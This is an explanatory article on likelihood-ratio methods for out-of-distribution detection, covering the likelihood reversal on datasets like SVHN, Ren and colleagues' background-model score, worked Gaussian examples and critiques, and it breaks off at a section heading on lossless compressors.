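# Likelihood-ratio methods for out-of-distribution detection that focus on semantic features

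## The detection problem and why likelihood alone fails

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the same distribution as a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution (ID). A classifier with ten classes of animals and vehicles gives one of those ten labels even to a photograph of a house number, often with high confidence. A detector gives each input a score, and inputs on the wrong side of a threshold go to a human or a fallback system instead.

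Likelihood-ratio methods are one family of detectors. They use two generative models, meaning models that give a probability for the input itself and not only for its label. The in-distribution model learns the training data. The comparison model stands in for OOD data, or for the features that ID and OOD inputs share. The score is the log-likelihood ratio (LLR),

LLR(x) = log p_in(x) − log p_comp(x),

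and a high value means in-distribution. Whatever both models predict equally well, such as a plain background, cancels in the subtraction. The remainder should reflect semantic features, the patterns that determine what an input is or means. The idea became popular after researchers found that the simpler score, log p_in(x) alone, can rank inputs backwards.

### What counts as out of distribution

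*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes data as a joint distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. Covariate shift changes P(X) but not the labels, as when the training set has photographs of dogs and the test set has drawings of dogs. Semantic shift changes P(Y), typically because new classes appear, and P(X) changes along with it. Most detection research targets semantic shift, because a good classifier should label the drawing of a dog correctly, but even a robust one cannot give the right label to a class it does not have. In medical imaging, however, a cautious designer may want to reject any input that departs from the training distribution, including images from a new scanner.

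The term OOD is sometimes used more loosely. In the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) counts a dog of a breed missing from the training set as OOD. In most work on likelihood ratios, though, an OOD input is one whose class is absent from the training classes.

How hard such an input is to detect depends on what else differs. *OpenOOD*, a suite of benchmarks published by Yang, Wang and colleagues in 2022, separates near-OOD data, which differ from the training data only in their classes, from far-OOD data, which also differ obviously in style or domain. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which hold similar photographs of other things, and the far sets include handwritten digits and close-ups of textures. The team removed 1,207 TinyImageNet images because they showed CIFAR-10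 classes. The line between near and far is partly convention. *OpenOOD* lists Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) as near to the handwritten digits of MNIST because the two share a plain background, while Valdenegro-Toro's table lists the same pair as far.

Outlier detection is often called OOD detection, but it is a different problem. An outlier is a point that is unusual among the observations. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it can still come from the training distribution. An OOD point comes from a different distribution and need not look unusual. Much of the confusion about likelihood comes from treating the two problems as one.

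### How to measure a detector

Detectors output a score, so the usual metrics measure how well the score separates ID from OOD test inputs. The common convention treats ID as the positive class, so a "false positive" is an OOD input that the detector accepts as ID. A false alarm in the everyday sense, where the detector flags an ID input as OOD, counts as a false negative.

The most common metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the score distinguishes ID from OOD inputs but tends to score OOD inputs higher.

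AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. The false positive rate at a fixed true positive rate, usually written FPR@95, measures performance at a single threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID inputs pass, so lower is better. A detector can have a respectable AUROC and a poor FPR@95, as in the worked example further on.

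The third metric is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC, or AUPR). Precision is the share of inputs flagged as positive that are positive, and recall is the share of all positives that the detector flags. AUPRC can be computed with either ID or OOD as the positive class. Its baseline depends on the share of positives in the test set, so a random score gets about 0.5 when half the inputs are positive and about 0.01 when one in a hundred is. Two AUPRC figures are comparable only if they use the same positive class and the same proportion of ID to OOD inputs.

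### From softmax outputs to a likelihood

A neural network that chooses among K options ends in K raw numbers, called logits. The softmax function turns logits a_1, …, a_K into probabilities,

y_k = exp(a_k) / Σ_j exp(a_j),

which are all positive and sum to one. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

In a classifier the options are the known classes. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, explains why the outputs of this class softmax approximate P(class | x), the probability of each class given the input. By Bayes' theorem,

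P(class | x) = p(x | class) · P(class) / p(x).

Dividing by p(x) makes the class probabilities sum to one, but it also removes information about how common the input is overall. An input can be very improbable under every class and still get a class probability near 1 if it is much more probable under one class than under the others. Li and colleagues give the example of a cat-dog classifier that confidently labels an airplane because the image contains a feature that separates cats from dogs. This failure is the main reason for wanting p(x) itself.

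Autoregressive models supply it by using softmax differently. They break an input into a sequence of symbols (words, letters, pixel values) and predict each symbol from the ones before it. The options in this predictive softmax are the possible next symbols. The chain rule of probability then gives the likelihood of the whole input as a product, or in logarithms a sum:

log p(x) = Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}).

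Suppose a language model gives "the" a probability of 0.05 as the first word, "cat" 0.01 after "the", and "sat" 0.1 after "the cat". The phrase has probability 0.00005 and log-probability −9.9. PixelCNN scores images the same way, predicting each colour value from the ones before it. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so its log-likelihood is a sum of 3,072 terms. Every term has equal weight, whether it comes from a dog's face or the lawn behind it.

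This literature also uses normalizing flows and variational autoencoders (VAEs). A normalizing flow uses an invertible network to map the input to a variable with a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, and computes the input's exact density. A VAE generates the input from hidden variables and only approximates its likelihood. For continuous data, p(x) is a density, so it can exceed 1, and only its integral over a region is a probability.

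### Bishop's rule and the house numbers

In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed using the density of the training inputs to detect unfamiliar ones in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, and applied the method to monitoring oil flow in pipelines. He was concerned that a trained network gives unreliable outputs on inputs that differ significantly from its training data. The method estimates the training density p(x) and flags every input x with p(x) ≤ λ, where λ is a chosen threshold. One might set λ so that 95% of the training distribution has density above it.

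For a long time the rule was impractical because nobody could fit a good density to images. Once deep generative models could, it looked ready for use. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested it in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on one dataset and measured the likelihood of test images from another. They reported bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a higher likelihood.

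| Glow trained on | Its own test images | Images from another dataset | That other dataset under a Glow trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 2.057 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 1.262 |

SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers. The model had trained only on animals and vehicles, yet it assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers than to CIFAR-10 test images, or even to its own training images, which averaged 3.386 bits per dimension. The gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between SVHN and the CIFAR-10 test images comes to about 3,300 bits over 3,072 dimensions, a factor of 2 to the power 3,300 in density between typical images of the two sets. Histograms showed the whole SVHN distribution shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few odd images were not responsible.

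Nalisnick and colleagues then tried to eliminate the effect, but PixelCNN and a VAE reproduced it. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models changed almost nothing, and the SVHN and CIFAR-10 curves never crossed during training, so stopping early would not have helped. A model trained on ImageNet assigned much higher likelihood to SVHN than to ImageNet, and modestly higher likelihood to both CIFAR sets. However, a Glow trained on SVHN does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN. Images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood of all, and one scored 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model.

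Their explanation is a second-order approximation. Let q be the OOD distribution and p* the training distribution, with roughly equal means. The gap in mean log-likelihood is then about

½ · Tr[ H · (Σ_q − Σ_p*) ],

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at the common mean, Tr is the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries), and the Σ are covariance matrices. Around a peak of the density H is negative. If the OOD data vary less than the training data, the bracket is negative as well, the product is positive, and the OOD data win. SVHN and CIFAR-10 fit the description. Their pixel means nearly coincide, and SVHN's variances in the three colour channels, summed over pixel positions, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. In the authors' words, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The account also predicts that greying an image, which shrinks its variance,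 should raise its likelihood, and it does.

For a restricted version of Glow that changes volume by the same factor at every input, the approximate likelihood gap favours SVHN at every parameter setting. The authors acknowledge that the approximation is crude, and it does not cover the ordinary Glow in the table. Still, the result suggests that better training would not fix the problem.

The experiment used small models from 2018, but some recent work still starts from the problem it exposed. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) begins with what it calls the likelihood paradox and lists likelihood ratios among several families of attempted fixes. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) cites a common explanation, which is that low-level features shared by many datasets dominate the likelihood and semantic content contributes little.

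### The same failure with a perfect model

"Paradox" is probably the wrong word. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, reproduce the reversal with two bell curves and no neural network. Let the ID data follow N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose the model has learned this density exactly. Let the OOD data follow a much narrower Gaussian with the same mean, say N(0, 0.1²). The log-density under the correct model is

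log p_in(x) = −½ log 2π − x²/2 = −0.919 − x²/2.

The average of x² is 1 for ID data and 0.01 for OOD data, so mean log-density is −1.42 for ID data and −0.92 for OOD data. (Zhang and Wischik mistakenly print the constant with a plus sign, which shifts both averages equally.) The OOD mean is 0.495 higher. The formula of Nalisnick and colleagues, which is exact for a Gaussian, gives the same difference, ½ × (−1) × (0.01 − 1) = 0.495.

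The density is a terrible detector here. A random ID point has a higher density than a random OOD point only when it lies closer to zero, so the AUROC is the probability of that, (2/π)·arctan(0.1) ≈ 0.063. Bishop's rule with a 95% threshold accepts every x between −1.96 and 1.96, which includes essentially all the OOD data.

A region with no training examples can still have high density. Valdenegro-Toro's notes still teach a version of the opposite view, that points outside the training set would get zero density and that density estimation is therefore the best method in theory. This view is unreliable in one dimension and can be badly wrong in many. Samples from a standard Gaussian in D dimensions concentrate in a thin shell at distance √D from the centre, which is about 55 when D = 3,072. The density is highest at the centre, where a sample practically never lands. Samples from the narrow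 distribution, extended to the same number of dimensions, lie about 5.5 from the centre. No training example would ever come near them, yet their mean log-density would exceed that of the ID data by about 1,500.

The example shows that the reversal can occur even with a perfect density model, so perfecting the model would not make the rule reliable. Glow and PixelCNN may still have had defects, and some later work attributes the reversal to particular architectures.

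Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, reach the same conclusion by showing that density depends on how the data are represented. Under an invertible, smooth change of representation f, the density at a point becomes p(x) / |J(x)|, where |J(x)| is the factor by which f stretches volume around x. The underlying objects stay the same, but their ranking by density can change arbitrarily. In the Gaussian example, applying the cumulative distribution function of N(0, 1), which maps the number line onto the interval from 0 to 1, makes the ID data uniform. Every point then has density 1, and this change of representation alone moves the AUROC from 0.063 to 0.5.

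Typicality tests flag inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as those whose likelihood is too low, by checking whether an input's log-density is close to the average for the distribution. Such a test would easily detect the narrow Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions. In the uniform representation, however, every point passes, so the test depends on the choice of coordinates just as the original rule did.

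### What the ratio adds

Now divide by the density of the OOD data. For the two Gaussians,

LLR(x) = log p_in(x) − log p_out(x) = 49.5x² − 2.30.

The score is lowest at zero, where OOD points cluster, and rises in both directions. It is negative when |x| < 0.216, where the narrow distribution is the more likely source, and positive further out, where the wide one is. The mean score is 47.2 for ID data and −1.81 for OOD data, so ID data now scores higher on average, as it should, and the AUROC is 0.937. Changing the representation no longer changes the score, because |J(x)| divides both densities and cancels in the ratio.

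If p_in and p_out are the true densities of the ID and OOD data, the mean LLR over ID data is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p_in to p_out, a measure of how far two distributions differ that is never negative. The mean over OOD data is minus the divergence in the other direction, so it is never positive. The average LLR therefore cannot show the reversal that Nalisnick and colleagues found in average likelihoods. As a rough check, their Glow model trained on SVHN gives SVHN test images 2.057 bits per dimension, while the one trained on CIFAR-10 gives them 2.389. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and the SVHN model as the denominator, the average LLR of these images is −0.332 × 3,072, or about −1,020 bits, which clearly indicates that they are OOD.

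The ratio is also the optimal score when both distributions are fully specified. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, among all tests that wrongly reject a given share of ID inputs, the one that rejects x when p_in(x) / p_out(x) falls below a threshold detects the most OOD inputs. Since this holds at every error rate, no other score has a higher ROC curve at any point, and the ratio maximises AUROC, as Zhang and Wischik note.

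Even an optimal detector can perform poorly. In the Gaussian example, its FPR@95 is 0.53, so a threshold that admits 95% of ID points also admits more than half of the OOD points. No detector can do better, because some ID points fall near zero.

The Bayesian version makes the same point about evidence. If a fraction α of incoming inputs is OOD, then

P(OOD | x) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α) · e^LLR(x)).

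The probability that an input is OOD falls steadily as the LLR rises, so thresholding one is equivalent to thresholding the other. At x = 0, the most suspicious value, the ratio is 10 to 1 in favour of OOD. With α = 0.5 this gives a probability of 0.91. With α = 0.01 it gives only 0.09, and a sensible operator would let the input pass. The ratio ranks inputs, but the best threshold depends on how common OOD inputs are and how serious each kind of error is.

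All of this requires knowing p_out, which is almost never possible in practice. The SVHN check above trained the comparison model on the data it was supposed to detect, but a deployed system's out-of-distribution inputs aren't known in advance. Practical methods therefore put a substitute in the denominator, such as a background model trained on corrupted copies of the training data, and the lemma then guarantees optimality only against that substitute.

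A wrong substitute can do real damage. Keep the same score, 49.5x² − 2.30, but let the OOD data that actually arrive follow a wide Gaussian, N(0, 3²):

| Score | AUROC, OOD data from N(0, 0.1²) | AUROC, OOD data from N(0, 3²) |
|---|---|---|
| log p_in(x) | 0.063 | 0.795 |
| LLR with N(0, 0.1²) as denominator | 0.937 | 0.205 |

Plain likelihood is the optimal score against the wide distribution, because it and the correct ratio both fall as |x| grows and so rank points identically.

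Plain likelihood is equivalent to a likelihood ratio with a constant denominator, because subtracting a constant from log p_in(x) doesn't change how inputs are ranked. Anyone who thresholds a density has therefore chosen a uniform OOD distribution, usually without noticing. Zhang and Wischik trace this interpretation to Bishop, who used the constant to express the assumption that novel inputs are spread evenly over a large region. That assumption is reasonable for faults in an oil pipeline but poor for photographs of house numbers, which are smooth and occupy a small part of the space of possible images. It also depends on how the inputs are represented, since a distribution that is uniform over pixel values is generally not uniform after a change of representation.

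## How to build the score from two models' softmax outputs

The best-known substitute for the unknown OOD distribution is the training data with random noise added. Ren, Liu and colleagues proposed it in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) while working on identifying bacteria from DNA, then tried it on images. They reasoned that noise destroys the patterns that make an input a shoe or a particular bacterium before it destroys the general look of the data, so a model of the noisy data should capture the background and little else.

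### The procedure

1. Train an autoregressive model on the ID training data in the usual way, by maximising log-likelihood. This is the in-distribution model, p_in.
2. Make a corrupted copy of the training data. At each position of each input, with probability μ (the mutation rate), replace the symbol with a random one. For DNA the choice is among the letters A, C, G and T, and for images among the 256 intensity values.
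3. Train a second model with the same architecture on the corrupted copy. This is the background model, p_bg. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network weights with strength λ, is optional here.
4. Give each new input, uncorrupted, to both models and compute LLR(x) = log p_in(x) − log p_bg(x).
5. Flag the input as OOD if the LLR falls below a threshold.

None of this requires class labels. It takes about twice the computation of a single generative model.

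The paper's text and pseudocode differ on how to replace a symbol, which matters when reimplementing the method. In the text, the replacement is always a different symbol, but in the pseudocode it is drawn from the whole alphabet, so some replacements change nothing. The difference is negligible for pixels. With four DNA letters, a quarter of the replacements have no effect, so a nominal μ of 0.2 is really 0.15.

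The mutation rate must be high enough to break up objects but low enough to leave the background learnable. At μ = 0.1, a 5 × 5 patch of pixels stays unchanged about 7% of the time. At μ = 0.3, this happens about once in 7,000 times, but two neighbouring pixels both stay unchanged half the time, so a network can still learn that neighbours tend to match. Ren and colleagues found that rates between 0.1 and 0.2 worked well in most of their experiments. Their best setting for Fashion-MNIST was μ = 0.3 with λ = 100. For CIFAR-10 it was μ = 0.1, and regularisation made no difference.

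The software company Seldon offers an open implementation. Its *Source code for alibi_detect.od.llr* follows the steps closely, with a default μ of 0.2, but flips the sign so that a high score means OOD. To set the threshold, Seldon's *Likelihood Ratios for Outlier Detection* suggests taking a batch in which the user knows roughly what share of the data is normal and cutting at the matching percentile. If the batch is all ID and the cut is at the 95th percentile, the detector rejects 5% of ID inputs, which is the operating point used for FPR@95.

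Zero has no special status as a threshold. Seldon's usage example for small greyscale images starts from a threshold of −100 on the flipped score, so it flags any image with an LLR below +100.

### What the ratio does to a softmax score

People sometimes describe this method as rescaling softmax scores. That is accurate for the predictive softmax of an autoregressive model. By the chain rule, the LLR is a sum over positions:

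LLR(x) = Σ_t log [ p_in(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) / p_bg(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) ].

At each position, the method divides the in-distribution model's probability for the symbol that occurred by the background model's probability for the same symbol in the same context. It does not use the probabilities of the other symbols. If the in-distribution model gives three options probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the background model gives each a third, the ratios are about 2, 0.7 and 0.3. These ratios do not sum to one, so they are not a probability distribution. If the first option occurred, the position adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the score.

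The division has to use normalised probabilities. A softmax output depends only on the differences between logits, so the raw logits of two networks aren't comparable. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for the in-distribution model and 5, 5 and 5 for the background model give the probabilities above. Subtracting the raw logits of the first option gives −3, which points towards OOD, while the correct log-ratio is +0.69. Writing a for the in-distribution model's logits, b for the background model's and k for the observed symbol, the correct term is

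(a_k − b_k) − (log Σ_j exp a_j − log Σ_j exp b_j).

The method does not rescale a classifier's class softmax, which no constant or temperature can turn back into p(x).

Even for images, "softmax" is slightly loose. The DNA model ends in a softmax over four letters, but the image experiments used PixelCNN++, a successor of PixelCNN with a different output. Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues (2017), in *PixelCNN++*, dropped the 256-way softmax partly because it treats intensities as unrelated categories, so the network has to learn from scratch that 128 is close to 127. Their model predicts a smooth distribution over intensity, a weighted mixture of bell-shaped logistic curves, and rounds it to whole values:

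P(v) = Σ_i π_i · [ σ((v + ½ − m_i)/s_i) − σ((v − ½ − m_i)/s_i) ],

where σ is the logistic function and curve i has weight π_i, centre m_i and width s_i. At v = 0 the formula also counts everything below zero. Pure black therefore collects a whole tail of the distribution, and the network can easily give it a probability close to 1. The likelihood ratio works with either kind of output, since all it needs is a probability for the observed value.

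### Why the background should cancel

Ren and colleagues justify the subtraction by imagining that each position carries a hidden label, background or semantic. Write x_B for the background symbols and x_S for the semantic ones. If the two groups are independent,

p(x) = p(x_B) · p(x_S),

and applying the same split to both models gives

LLR(x) = [log p_in(x_B) − log p_bg(x_B)] + [log p_in(x_S) − log p_bg(x_S)].

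Two assumptions turn this into a semantic score. First, both models fit the background equally well, so the first bracket is roughly zero. Second, the in-distribution model is sharper on the semantic part, because the noise has blurred those patterns in the background model's training data. Probabilities sum to one, so a sharper model assigns more probability to the patterns of the training classes and less to everything else. The second bracket is then positive for familiar patterns and negative for unfamiliar ones.

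The score is computed without the hidden labels that mark each position as semantic or background. In the published NeurIPS 2019 reviews of the paper, Reviewer 1 asks how to identify the semantic positions in a test input. The score instead sums over every position and relies on the background terms cancelling.

This example of the arithmetic uses sequences of ten symbols, eight background and two semantic. The probabilities are those the models assign to the symbols that occurred. The OOD sequence has the plainer background.

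| | ID sequence | OOD sequence |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution model, eight background symbols | 0.25 each | 0.5 each |
| In-distribution model, two semantic symbols | 0.9 each | 0.1 each |
| log p_in(x) | −11.3 | −10.2 |
| Background model, eight background symbols | 0.25 each | 0.5 each |
| Background model, two semantic symbols | 0.3 each | 0.3 each |
| log p_bg(x) | −13.5 | −8.0 |
| LLR | +2.2 | −2.2 |

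Plain likelihood is higher for the OOD sequence. The in-distribution model gives each of its semantic symbols one-ninth the probability it gives those in the in-distribution sequence, but the eight easily predicted background symbols outweigh this. In the likelihood ratio, each background term is log 1 = 0, so the score depends only on the two semantic symbols. It is 2 log(0.9/0.3) = +2.2 for the in-distribution sequence and 2 log(0.1/0.3) = −2.2 for the OOD sequence.

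The example also shows how much the method depends on the first assumption. Suppose the background model predicts the OOD sequence's background a little worse than the in-distribution model does, giving each symbol a probability below 0.5. Each of the eight positions then adds a small positive amount to the OOD score. If the probability falls below 0.29, the OOD sequence again outscores the ID one. A mismatch too small to matter at one position can change the ranking when it repeats across most of the input, and in a photograph it can repeat thousands of times. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), which proposes a rival score, lists three drawbacks of the method: it needs two models that capture the background equally well, extra training, and two hyperparameters.

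In fact the assumption can't hold exactly, because the noise itself gets in the way. Let K be the size of the alphabet. A perfectly trained background model would give symbol v the probability

(1 − μ) · r(v) + μ/K,

where r(v) is the probability that the original symbol was v, given the corrupted symbols before it. Even if the original was certain to be black, the prediction stops at 1 − μ + μ/K. With μ = 0.3 and 256 intensities this is 0.70, while the in-distribution model can go almost to 1. Every perfectly predictable black pixel then adds about 0.36 to the LLR instead of nothing, and an image with 200 more of them gains about 71. For Fashion-MNIST against MNIST this pushes in the wrong direction, since the digits have more black pixels than the clothes. The method can still work, but only if the object pixels outweigh the residue.

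The same formula gives reason to doubt the second assumption. When the preceding pixels form an unbroken picture, they are almost certainly uncorrupted. A perfect background model's predictions would then be the in-distribution model's predictions mixed with a little uniform noise, so it would predict the next original pixel about as well. Noise alone therefore probably doesn't remove semantic content from the background model. A real network loses that content because its training data rarely include a whole object and it has limited capacity to learn from the fragments. This would explain why L2 regularisation can help. Ren and colleagues recommend it to prevent memorisation, and it makes the background model worse at capturing the semantic detail it is meant to miss.

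### The image experiments

Ren and colleagues tested the score on two pairs of datasets where plain likelihood was known to fail, Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and CIFAR-10 against SVHN. For each pair, they trained both PixelCNN++ models on the first dataset, scored equal numbers of test images from each dataset, and repeated the experiment ten times from new random starting points. They chose μ and λ using other OOD images, letters for the first pair and greyscale CIFAR-10 for the second.

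The in-distribution models reproduced the reversal, assigning higher likelihoods to out-of-distribution images than to in-distribution ones. MNIST averaged 1.64 bits per dimension and Fashion-MNIST 2.92, so the average digit took about 1,000 fewer bits to encode than the average garment. SVHN averaged 2.15 and CIFAR-10 3.20, a gap close to the one Nalisnick and colleagues measured with Glow.

The team compared the ratio with several other detectors. Maximum class probability is the largest value in a classifier's softmax output, and an ensemble averages the class probabilities of several separately trained classifiers. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input lies from the nearest class in a classifier's internal features. WAIC averages an input's log-likelihood over several generative models and subtracts the variance across them. The last detector is a binary classifier trained to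 distinguish clean training images from corrupted ones.

| Mean AUROC | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.089 | 0.095 |
| Likelihood ratio, noise only | 0.973 | 0.931 |
| Likelihood ratio, noise and L2 | 0.994 | 0.930 |
| Maximum class probability | 0.734 | 0.910 |
| Ensemble of 5 classifiers | 0.839 | 0.937 |
| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | 0.857 | 0.946 |
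| Mahalanobis distance | 0.942 | 0.728 |
| WAIC, 5 generative models | 0.221 | 0.146 |
| Binary classifier, clean or corrupted | 0.455 | 0.508 |

On the first pair, the ratio is clearly the best score. With a threshold that admits 80% of the clothes, plain likelihood also admits essentially every digit, while the ratio admits one in a thousand. On the second pair, the ratio corrects the failure of plain likelihood but has no advantage over a decent classifier. The submitted version of the paper compared the ratio only with plain likelihood on this pair. The meta-reviewer asked for the ensemble results as well, because they were slightly better (NeurIPS, 2019), and the final paper includes them in its appendix. The classifiers used class labels and the ratio did not, so the comparison isn't quite even.

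The gap to the ensembles is also small compared with the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports a standard error of 0.042 for the regularised ratio's AUROC, but this is probably a standard deviation. For the share of SVHN images that pass when 80% of ID images do, the paper gives a mean of 0.066 and a standard error of 0.123, and ten numbers between 0 and 1 cannot have both. Even as a standard deviation, 0.123 means that some runs were much worse than the average.

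There is good evidence that background drives the likelihood on the greyscale pair. An image's log-likelihood correlated at 0.85 with its share of zero-valued (black) pixels. The highest-likelihood images were mostly sandals among the clothes and ones among the digits, which leave most of the frame empty. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Machine Learning Models* (Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) attributes MNIST's higher scores to its much larger number of background pixels.

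To see which pixels contribute most to the ratio, the team mapped individual images, shading each pixel first by its log-probability and then by its log-ratio. The black background dominates the likelihood maps, while the garment or digit dominates the ratio maps. Seldon reproduced this pattern with its own implementation on the same two datasets, where both models gave the background pixels high probability and the ratio cancelled it. The maps make the explanation plausible, but the paper does not measure how well the highlighted pixels coincide with the objects.

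Among the in-distribution clothes, shirts and bags with a typical shape received the highest ratios, and striped dresses and sandals with high straps received the lowest. The score is low for rare members of known classes as well as for members of unknown classes, so some false alarms will be unusual clothes.

Photographs are a harder case because most of their pixels are neither plain background nor obviously part of an object's meaning. On CIFAR-10, the full PixelCNN++ of Salimans and colleagues achieved 2.92 bits per dimension. A shallower version with a receptive field of only 15 × 8 pixels achieved 3.03, and its samples lacked global structure. Being able to represent whole objects therefore lowered the total of about 3 bits by roughly 0.11. Nearly all of the likelihood comes from local regularities such as smooth surfaces and continuing edges, so a ratio meant to isolate the semantic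 part has to cancel them very precisely.

The results depend on seemingly minor choices of hyperparameters, preprocessing and training length. In one tabulated run on Fashion-MNIST, the AUROC against the pictures of letters ranged from 0.358 to 0.798 across nine combinations of μ and λ. The combination of μ = 0.1 and λ = 100 scored 0.414, which is worse than chance. When the team instead tuned on lightly corrupted images of clothes, it selected this same combination, which then scored 0.958 against the digits in MNIST. Rescaling the input intensities to between −1 and 1 and training the network for longer lowered the Fashion-MNIST result from 0.994 to 0.936, whereas on CIFAR-10 rescaling gave more stable results.

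### The independence objection

The derivation assumes that background and semantic content are independent. Reviewer 1's main objection in the NeurIPS reviews was that real variation often affects both. For example, darkening a photograph of a dog on a lawn changes both the dog and the lawn. In DNA, the proportion of G and C, which the paper treats as a background statistic, also depends partly on which bacterium the sequence comes from.

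The objection is correct about the formula. Suppose half the training photographs are dark and half are bright, and a background pixel and an object pixel always match in brightness. Each pixel is dark with probability 0.5. Assuming independence gives a dark pair a probability of 0.25 instead of the true 0.5. It also gives 0.25 to a bright object pixel paired with a dark background pixel, a combination that never occurs.

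For autoregressive models, though, the derivation doesn't need independence. The chain rule is exact, and each term is already conditional on all the earlier symbols, so the sum over positions can be split into background and semantic terms however much they depend on each other. The cancellation requires the two models to assign the same probabilities to background symbols given the symbols before them. For example, if both have learned that a dark lawn stays dark, those terms still cancel. This requirement is a stricter version of the first assumption, because the context of a background pixel may include part of the object, and the noise has made the background model worse at modeling objects.

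Brightness can still affect the score through the object's own pixels. In the earlier ID sequence with ten symbols, darkening might make the two semantic symbols look unfamiliar, so that the in-distribution model's probability for each falls from 0.9 to 0.2 while the background model's stays at 0.3. The LLR would then drop from +2.2 to −0.8, even if the background cancels perfectly. The detector would reject a familiar object because of a change in lighting, which is a covariate shift, not the semantic shift the score is meant to detect.

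The image experiments do not vary brightness on its own, so they do not show how often this happens. Other work shows that the effect the ratio must cancel is large. *Shaken, and Stirred* (Umapathi, Chauhan and colleagues, 2022) reports that a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 gave images of a single uniform colour log-likelihoods from about −20,000 to 0, depending only on the colour. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Neural Rendering Generative Models* (2019) reports that a different kind of generative model, also trained on CIFAR-10, tended to give higher likelihoods to images with dull backgrounds than to images with high contrast. With swings this large, the two models would have to agree very closely on colour and contrast for the ratio to be unaffected by them.

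A defender of the method can drop the split into background and semantics. Zhang and Wischik point out that the score is an ordinary likelihood ratio, with the background model as a proxy for the OOD distribution. It remains a valid test of clean data against corrupted data even if background and semantics are not independent. On this view, the reviewer's objection undermines only the interpretation of the score.

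I find this defence less reassuring than it sounds, because a test of clean against corrupted images isn't what anyone wants.

 

The binary classifier in the table was trained to distinguish clean images from corrupted ones, with mutation rates of up to 0.1. Given equal numbers of clean and corrupted images, the log-odds of a perfect classifier would equal the log-likelihood ratio between the two distributions, so in theory it computes the same kind of score as the two generative models. But it performed at about chance on both pairs. Ren and colleagues suggest that features that detect corruption may not carry over to other OOD inputs. The success of the generative version must then come largely from how two imperfect networks behave on images unlike their training data, which no theorem about likelihood ratios covers.

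There is some evidence that this behaviour changes with the network. Umapathi and colleagues retested the ratio with a simpler PixelCNN++ on eleven training datasets, got worse results than the original ones, and described its success as architecture dependent. Their own method, which compares an image's likelihood with that of rotated and mirrored copies, did about 80% better on average for natural images. If that figure compares average AUROCs, the likelihood ratio's average was at most 0.56.

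## Choosing the comparison model

A model trained on noisy copies of the training data is one of several choices for the denominator. Zhang and Wischik describe these choices in a single framework, in which every likelihood-ratio detector uses a proxy for the unknown OOD distribution as its denominator. The methods then differ mainly in how they construct the proxy. Valdenegro-Toro points out that anyone using a background model still has to work out what the background statistics are and train a model of them.

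Zhang and Wischik find "semantics" hard to define rigorously, and propose that the semantic features of the ID data are those the proxy lacks. What counts as semantic then depends on the proxy chosen for the denominator. If the proxy models general photographs, the semantic features of CIFAR-10 are whatever distinguishes its animals and vehicles from other photographs. If it models small pixel neighbourhoods, they include everything larger than a neighbourhood, even the layout of the background. If it models noisy copies, the absence of noise counts as semantic, which is why predictable black pixels still contributed to the score. The definition accurately describes what a ratio measures, but doesn't guarantee that the user cares about those features.

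### What a wrong choice costs

Take the Gaussian example again, with ID data from N(0, 1) and OOD data from N(0, 0.1²). Suppose the designer expects novel inputs to be widely spread and chooses N(0, 3²), with variance 9, as the comparison model. The score is

LLR(x) = log 3 − x²/2 + x²/18 = 1.10 − 0.44x².

The score is highest at zero, where the OOD points cluster. Its mean is 1.09 for OOD data and 0.65 for ID data. Since the score falls steadily as |x| grows, it ranks points exactly as plain likelihood does, so adding the second model leaves the AUROC at 0.063.

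The proxy doesn't have to be accurate, though. With N(0, s²) as the comparison model,

LLR(x) = log s − ½(1 − 1/s²)x².

Any s below 1 makes the score rise with |x| and gives the best achievable AUROC, 0.937. Any s above 1 gives 0.063. The result depends on whether the proxy differs from the ID data in the same direction as the real OOD data. Images can vary in thousands of directions, so a proxy can differ in the same direction as the OOD data in smoothness but not in colour.

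### A lossless compressor

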